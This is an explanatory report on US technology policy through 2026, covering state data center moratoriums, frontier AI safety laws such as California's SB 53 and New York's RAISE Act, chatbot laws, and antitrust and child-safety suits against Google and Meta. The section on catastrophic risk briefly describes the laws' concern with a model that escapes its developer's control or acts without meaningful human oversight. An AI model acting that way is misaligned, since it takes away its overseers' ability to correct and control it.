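Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and statewide moratoriums were under discussion in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch. Maine came within one House vote of enacting the first statewide moratorium.

New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14. The order pauses state environmental permits for these centers for up to a year while the state writes rules for them. Hochul also wants to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for massive data centers, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers Launched by Governor*. The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act alone (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts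 one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The order is addressed to state agencies, but it binds developers in practice because they cannot lawfully build without the permits. However, a governor could revoke the order more easily than a statute could be repealed.

More states may follow. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause, Ruddock reports.

Rules on electricity rates let construction continue but are meant to keep its costs from being passed on to other customers. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts, and its utility builds lines and a substation for that amount, but the data center uses only 50. Without a special rule, households and other businesses could end up paying for much of the unused equipment. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission approved a rule requiring AEP Ohio's new data center customers above 25 megawatts to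 pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Under that rule, the data center in this example would have to pay for 85 megawatts.

Such a rule addresses the most common complaint more directly than a moratorium does, and developers can't avoid it by moving to another town in the utility's territory. In Georgia, voters elect the commission that sets these rules. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 after campaigning on utility bills, and they gained control by winning a third in November 2026.

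### Washington's response

The federal government has tried to speed up data center construction while calming anger about electricity bills. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to accelerate permits. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades, even if they don't use the power.

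The pledge is voluntary, but a state commission could make much of it binding by writing the same terms into its rates, as Ohio had already begun to do. There was little sign in November that the pledge had helped with voters, although earlier polling had found that support for moratoriums weakened when companies covered electricity costs.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act the same month. It would halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, protect workers, and keep data centers from raising utility bills or damaging the environment. Senator Josh Hawley, a prominent Republican, endorsed a nationwide moratorium on November 11 (Mathis, 2026, *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*). Such a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president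 who wants more data centers.

### Whether the limits only move construction

Critics of local bans say that developers will build somewhere else. The developer Tract did so within three months. DC Blox withdrew a project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and returned in February with a smaller building on the same site, on land that did not need rezoning. Mathis cites Politico's prediction that the midterm results were unlikely to stop the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive, and that large companies might shift to states with fewer restrictions.

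Developers are finding it harder to escape local opposition by moving their projects. By early 2026, opposition groups were active in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida that are restricting data centers before anyone has proposed one. A real estate broker who handles data center deals told Fortune (2026) that opponents had used door-to-door campaigns and yard signs against seven or eight of his recent projects. Because Data Center Watch counts a relocated project as a new one, its totals don't show how much construction communities prevented and how much they only pushed elsewhere.

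Relocation can also leave a town worse off. If the developer builds in the next county on the same grid, the town's residents may still face higher bills, while that county gets the tax revenue. The town's residents do avoid the noise, the traffic and the demand on their water supply, which may be reason enough for people living beside the proposed site to oppose it.

The other half of the objection is correct, because these limits put no duty on how companies build or use AI. A zoning ban is binding, but it regulates land use. A developer turned away from Wilmington can train the same model in another state without running any additional safety tests. A ban can still delay a company's expansion, and a national moratorium like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would use that delay to force Congress to act on AI safety.

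## State AI laws, 2024–2026

Congress enacted little on AI beyond the Take It Down Act, but states passed hundreds of AI laws. Only a minority put duties on AI companies, and the best known of those mostly require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it.

### How many laws bind companies

MultiState, a government relations firm, has the most consistent yearly count of state AI bills and laws. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 AI bills introduced in 2023. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025.

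Of those 144 laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to government, and 27 contained no mandates (some just set up a study group). The other 28, about one in five, placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of these covered a single profession or use of AI.

Supporters of federal preemption prefer to cite the number of bills. David Sacks pointed to 1,200 bills as a sign that fifty states were going in fifty directions. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) instead looked at 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, from 12 states, regulated developers or deployers of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) used a narrower definition and found that 14 states had passed 27 measures affecting private companies.

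In 2026 lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). New York University, whose count runs higher than MultiState's, counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with a new law fell by a larger share, from 39 to 29, although ten of the remaining legislatures were still in session. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) suggests that federal threats may have discouraged some states. The threats may also have influenced what states chose to regulate, since many of the new laws dealt with children's safety and data centers, which Trump's December order had treated more leniently.

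### The main laws compared

Three of the states in the table regulate "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have heavier duties.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Takes effect | Changes before or after passage |
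|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of AI for decisions such as hiring and lending | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess risks | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | Never; first due in February 2026, then on June 30 | Replaced in May 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Much the same group | Tell people about the AI; explain bad outcomes; offer human review | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 | xAI's lawsuit could delay it |
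| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | Audits removed before passage |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier developers | As in California, plus registration | Attorney general; a financial regulator supervises | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 | Rewritten in March 2026 |
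| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 2027 for registration; 2028 for frameworks and audits | Mostly copied from California and New York |
| Texas TRAIGA (2025) | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | Do not build AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | January 1, 2026 | Many duties on companies removed before passage |
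| California SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the bot is AI; have a suicide protocol; protect minors | People harmed, by suing | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | January 1, 2026 | More chatbot laws in 2026 |

Texas's law is narrower than it sounds. A company violates the rule on discrimination only if it intended to discriminate, and Hayden notes that a worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove intent. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing.

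### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was much stricter than the law it later enacted. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). The bill required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*). It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and let the attorney general sue developers whose violations caused harm.

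Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, surveyed Californians three times that summer and found 59%, 65% and 70% support for the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against.

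The wording explains most of the gap. The institute's July question described safety tests and liability for companies that failed to take precautions and whose models then caused a catastrophe. The Chamber's question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and jobs leaving California. The Chamber's question was more misleading, since few small startups spend $100 million training a model. But the institute's question gave no reason to oppose the bill, and respondents who were hearing of the bill for the first time had little else to go on. Neither poll can show how Californians would have felt after a real public debate.

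Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) made two main objections. The first was that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The second was that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the first argument meant Newsom was rejecting the bill for not going far enough.

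Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. The group advised against using computing power alone to decide which companies to cover, and it did not endorse any bill.

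Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed most of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law kept the 10^26 threshold and applied its heavier duties to an even smaller group of companies than SB 1047 had. It also applies regardless of how a model is used. SB 53 therefore met neither of the objections in the veto message, so they probably didn't decide the matter. The difference was that SB 53 demanded less of companies. New York's bill was similarly scaled back after the legislature passed it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

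| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
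| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The penalties shrank too. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The fines would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislature chose the same amounts, but the state later cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

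### How a company's own plan binds it

The frontier laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They cover incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

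California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and to follow it. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will check the safeguards on any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer releases such a model without the check, California can fine it up to $1 million. By contrast, Marlow, the invented company with the AI tutor, could break a pledge to politicians without breaking the law.

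The developer can still weaken the promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, although fines for multiple violations can add up.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nonetheless calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defense, and the laws give officials information they would otherwise lack. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from models they are using internally, which the public may never see. But if a company's framework is weak, the laws give officials little to enforce.

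### New York's rewrite and Illinois's audits

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it right afterward, as New York governors can do. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". New York Law Journal (2025) attributed the changes to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties, and observed that the amended law went no further in substance than California's.

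New York kept some powers that California lacks. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until they file an ownership statement and pay a fee. This is closer to registering a business than to getting a license, since the filing doesn't cover model safety.

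Illinois's AI law includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that from January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

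OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the bill for the advocacy group Secure AI, said a model could still be too risky to release even if an auditor confirmed that the company had done everything in its framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

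### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious state attempt to regulate how companies use AI, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis criticized its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. Legislators postponed it once, then replaced it in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to start.

Under Colorado's 2024 AI law, an employer using software to rank job applicants would have needed a risk management program and regular impact assessments. Both the employer and the software's developer would have owed a duty of care to prevent discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law drops these requirements. Instead, the employer must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the software's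 role. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, which the employer must allow where "commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the software. Such a review could help a rejected applicant more than an impact assessment that only the company reads. But an applicant who never suspects a problem won't ask for a review, and the law no longer requires anyone to check whether the software rejects one group more often than another. Existing discrimination laws still apply, and the new act divides liability under them between developer and employer according to fault. Brennen describes 2026 as a year of "near total collapse" for broad laws against algorithmic discrimination.

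### Chatbots, the main subject of 2026

Laws on companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, have spread much faster. Parents had sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides, and California responded in October 2025 with SB 243. Operators must keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and take steps to prevent it from producing sexually explicit images. Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots.

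By July 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 100 companion chatbot bills that year and enacted 14. Six of the states that enacted them had Democratic governors and legislatures, and eight had Republican ones. Most of the laws built on those that California and New York had passed in 2025, but Republican bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental controls.

Colorado passed one of the more detailed chatbot safety laws the same month it weakened its general AI law. From January 2027, chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and report yearly to the state. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, they also may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. California enacted several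 more bills on chatbots and digital replicas of real people in 2026.

The chatbot laws fit the theory that scandals quickly lead to binding rules. California passed its law about a year after the first widely reported chatbot lawsuit. The laws on frontier AI models fit the theory less well, because no AI catastrophe preceded them.

Republican and Democratic states both passed several other kinds of AI law in 2026. Iowa and Washington restricted health insurers' use of AI, and at least six such laws passed in the first half of the year. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated the use of AI to vary prices. Connecticut also protected whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, but did not adopt the rest of California's approach.

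### Enforcement so far

The enforcement record is short, mostly because the laws are new. Of those in the table, only SB 53, SB 243 and TRAIGA were in force by December 2026, so no company could yet owe a penalty under the others. In Colorado, the court order that paused the 2024 law also covers its replacement. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur before the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. The state has still continued to write the detailed rules.

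In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows how much a prosecutor's case could depend on wording that the company chose.

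Outsiders will find most violations harder to spot. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency services office, which doesn't have to publish an anonymized summary until 2027.

State laws have an advantage over the TikTok ban, which failed because the only official who could enforce it worked for the president. Voters elect the attorneys general of all five states in the table, so a president can't order them not to enforce the laws. SB 243 also lets people sue for themselves. The damages for one user are small, but they could add up across the millions of people who use a popular chatbot, and a court could also order the company to change its product.

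### Why states act when Congress does not

One-party control is the usual explanation for why states have been able to pass AI laws. In most states a single party holds the governorship and both chambers, and most state senates have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. This explanation fits the frontier laws, which have passed only in states run by Democrats, but it fits AI laws in general less well. Brennen found that 69% of states under full Democratic control and 61% of those under full Republican control had enacted an AI law by July 2026. Many of these laws also passed by margins too large for a minority party to have blocked them. Minnesota passed its nudification ban almost unanimously even though its House was evenly split between the parties.

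Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year, which forces decisions because a bill that misses the deadline usually has to wait for the next session. Colorado's replacement law went from introduction to the governor's signature in two weeks at the end of the session, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. But deadlines also cause bills to fail, and a special session in 2025 had only delayed the old law. Both the deadline and xAI's lawsuit pushed Colorado legislators toward a weaker law.

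Ballot initiatives gave California its privacy law, but they can't explain much of the state AI legislation from 2024 to 2026. New York, Illinois and Texas don't let citizens put an ordinary statute on the ballot. California faced a real threat of an initiative because OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed rival measures on chatbots and children, which they merged in January 2026. That threat may have encouraged legislators to pass chatbot bills that year, though Governor Newsom and the legislature had already acted once without it.

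Political ambition is a more convincing explanation of legislators' support for AI laws than of governors'. At the signing ceremony for Illinois's law, Governor JB Pritzker accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests", which did not hurt him as a possible presidential candidate. But Newsom, another likely candidate, vetoed the strictest bill, Hochul weakened New York's, and Polis campaigned against a law he had signed. Each had to worry that companies might leave the state or pay for attack ads. The sponsors had more to gain from the bills, and both Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, went on to run for Congress.

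The ease of copying probably matters more than any of these factors. Once California had found terms that its governor would sign and large developers would accept, New York and Illinois could adopt the same definitions with little risk. A bill's supporters need to win in only one of fifty legislatures to get started, whereas in Congress they have to get past every obstacle in the same institution. The drawback is that later states start from terms the first governor and the industry have already accepted, although Illinois's audits show that a later law can be stronger than the one it copies.

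### Patchwork or national standard

The case for one national standard depends partly on the cost of differing state rules. Jones (2026) objects to that cost on behalf of the Computer & Communications Industry Association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, warns that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) advises companies to plan for 50 regulatory frameworks.

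The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is weak for frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the Illinois law part of an "emerging patchwork", but Latham & Watkins expects compliance programs built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments until the audits begin. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework". A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

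The strictest state's rule can also become the national one because companies find it cheaper to have a single policy. In 2019, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in California's privacy law to customers across the country. Frontier AI laws should spread especially easily. Anyone in the country can read a framework published for California, and a developer has little reason to train a less carefully tested model for other states. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. An OpenAI representative told them that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel".

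There is still little evidence that state AI laws change companies' practices nationwide. Several of the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so publishing them nationwide now doesn't show that the law changed their behavior. Illinois's audits will be a better test, because if a company changes its practices everywhere in response to an audit's findings, the law's effect will be hard to dispute.

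Companies don't always apply the strictest state's rule nationwide. When states began requiring age checks for pornography, the owner of Pornhub blocked users in many of them. A chatbot operator could likewise vary its product by state or withdraw it from some states. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is most persuasive for age checks. Applying the strictest state's checks nationwide might mean collecting identity documents from adults everywhere, and a small company would have to pay for either that or different versions by state.

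## Lawsuits and investigations under existing law, 2020–2026

While legislators debated new laws, government lawyers and families sued technology companies under existing ones, such as the Sherman Act of 1890, state bans on deceptive business practices and the common law of negligence. These suits don't need votes in Congress, and the major federal ones continued after the presidential administration changed. The government's attempts to break up Google and Meta have failed so far. Suits over harm to children have achieved more, and since August 2026 a court order has limited how long teenagers can use Instagram.

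### Google search, from Trump to Biden and back

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google on October 20, 2020, two weeks before Trump lost the election. They accused the company of illegally protecting its monopoly in search by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make Google the default search engine. Biden's appointees took over the case and tried it in the fall of 2023 before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington.

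Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. Google handled about 90% of American searches and paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine. Few people change a default, so the deals kept other search engines from getting the users and click data they needed to improve.

Biden's Justice Department then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The second Trump administration repeated the request in March 2025 but dropped a demand that Google also sell its stakes in AI companies. In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale, partly because he thought AI chatbots were becoming competitors to Google. He barred exclusive deals for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini AI app, and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Google can still pay to be the default search engine, because Mehta expected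 a ban on payments to hurt the phone and browser companies that rely on them.

Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's main argument: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold Mehta's finding of a monopoly but reverse his decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Without a ban on paying for default placement, the states argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to pay for future defaults. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as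 December 9, 2026, more than six years after the suit began.

### Google's advertising business

In January 2023 the Biden administration and several states sued Google again, this time over the tools that place ads on websites. A news site uses a program called an ad server to offer its empty ad spaces, and an exchange auctions each space to advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server and the leading exchange. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together, so that a site wanting full access to the exchange's bids had to use Google's ad server.

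The Trump administration asked Brinkema to make Google sell the exchange. The administration's lawyers warned that if Google kept everything, it could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google answered that breaking up a system handling 55 million requests a second would endanger the websites that depend on it.

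On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale and instead told Google to change how it runs the system, including by opening its ad placement technology to competitors. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed". Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the requirement to open the technology but may still appeal the rest.

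Investors have not treated these rulings as serious setbacks. The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% between Mehta's decision and Brinkema's, mostly because of enthusiasm for AI.

### How the FTC lost to Meta

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. It argued that the company had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to avoid competing with them, and asked the court to undo both purchases. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not shown that Facebook had a monopoly. Lina Khan's FTC filed a more detailed version two months later, and Trump's new appointees took it to trial in April 2025.

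Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The statute that let the FTC sue covers present or imminent violations, so he required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking" apps, which people use to keep up with friends and family, and excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people now used Meta's apps, TikTok and YouTube mainly to watch videos from strangers, and readily switched between them. With TikTok included in the market, Meta's share was too small to count as a monopoly.

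The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case. Meta replies that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The passage of time clearly helped Meta, because TikTok was much smaller when the FTC sued and Meta later redesigned its feeds to resemble TikTok's. A ruling in 2021 on the same market definition might well have favored the FTC.

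Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three attempts to break up a major technology company have failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pressing sellers to use its warehouses. The Justice Department accuses Apple of making it hard to switch from an iPhone by restricting competing apps and devices. Amazon's trial was originally set for October 2026, and the judge last rescheduled it for February 2027.

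| Case | Filed | Tried | Ruling | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020, under Trump | 2023, under Biden | Illegal monopoly; Chrome not sold | Both sides appealing |
| Meta | December 2020, under Trump | 2025, under Trump | No current monopoly | FTC appealing |
| Google advertising | January 2023, under Biden | 2024, under Biden; remedies in 2025, under Trump | Illegal monopolies; exchange not sold | Google appealing |
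| Amazon | September 2023, under Biden | Not yet | None | Awaiting trial |
| Apple | March 2024, under Biden | Not yet | None | Awaiting trial |

### What elections changed in the antitrust cases

Elections seem to have made little difference to the rulings. Administrations of both parties sought to break up Google, and the judges refused for reasons that had little to do with which party held the White House. Trump's FTC kept pursuing Meta even after Mark Zuckerberg lobbied the president in person for a settlement.

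A new administration has more influence over what the government demands and what it will accept. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped seeking to break up Microsoft. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the demand that Google sell its AI investments. Before the Meta trial, the FTC initially wanted $30 billion to settle and Zuckerberg offered $450 million, according to press reports. If the agency had accepted his offer, the case would have ended with a payment and no ruling.

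The states limit this influence in the Google cases because they are also plaintiffs. If the Justice Department settled the search appeal, the states could still seek a ban on default payments.

### Suing over the design of an app

Thousands of families, school districts and local governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, claiming that the companies knowingly built apps that are addictive to children. Many of these plaintiffs have avoided Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, by basing their claims on the apps' features instead of the posts.

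Suppose a 12-year-old develops an eating disorder after months of watching videos until 3 a.m. If her parents sue because the videos promoted extreme diets, Section 230 protects the app, since other people made the videos. A suit over autoplay and nighttime notifications would instead concern features the company built. A federal appeals court accepted this kind of argument in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents of young men killed in a high-speed crash argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, and the court let them sue because Snap could have removed it without monitoring anyone's messages.

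Courts have disagreed on how far the argument goes. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal suits in California, ruled on each disputed feature separately. She let claims proceed over weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete, but ruled that Section 230 blocked design claims over endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. Carolyn Kuhl, the state judge in Los Angeles, rejected the claim that an app is legally a defective product, but allowed a broader negligence claim covering features such as endless scrolling.

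Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warned against celebrating these cases, even though the blog considers Meta "a terrible company". The main difficulty is that autoplay does no harm if the videos are dull. If a feature is dangerous only because of the posts it delivers, a duty to redesign it may amount to a duty to control the posts, and a small forum could face the same kind of lawsuits as Instagram. This objection is serious for claims about recommendations but weaker for claims about notifications at 3 a.m., which can keep a child awake whatever they contain.

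### The 2026 verdicts

A 20-year-old woman known as KGM brought the first Los Angeles case to go to trial. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, arguing that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and YouTube also planned to appeal.

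The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury sided with the state in a suit over harm to children on Meta's platforms and set a $375 million penalty. IAPP reported that a New Mexico court ordered a further $1 billion in August for child endangerment. In October, a judge in the state imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

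That last penalty is five times what Facebook agreed to pay the FTC in 2019 and equals nearly $12,000 for each resident of New Mexico. Meta has said it will appeal, and an appeals court may find the amount excessive.

Most of the private cases never reach a jury. The next two teenagers chosen for trial in Los Angeles each settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with every company. In late October, Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Each settlement helps the plaintiff but delays a higher court's ruling on whether the design argument avoids Section 230.

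### The states' settlement with Meta

State attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, soon after Frances Haugen released Facebook's internal documents. Dozens of them sued in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The four states at trial wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, 2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, started testifying the following Tuesday, and settlement talks reportedly began that evening. The two sides announced a deal the next day.

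The agreement covers 47 states, and Texas made its own for more than $1 billion. Under the terms that the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes, Meta must:

- limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction;
- silence notifications to them at night and during school hours;
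- hide the number of likes from them and offer a feed that an algorithm has not personalized;
- try to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13;
- give an independent auditor broad access, and let the auditor take concerns to the attorneys general.

Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, which turned these promises into a court order. The order is binding oversight, and it is much more specific than the 2019 Facebook order. It includes default time limits. The judge had ruled in 2023 that plaintiffs could not demand such limits through a design claim, so the states may have won more by settling than they could have at trial.

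Meta will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure averages less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. New Mexico has won far more on its own, though the appeals are not over. The private injury suits and the school districts' suits continue, according to PPC Land.

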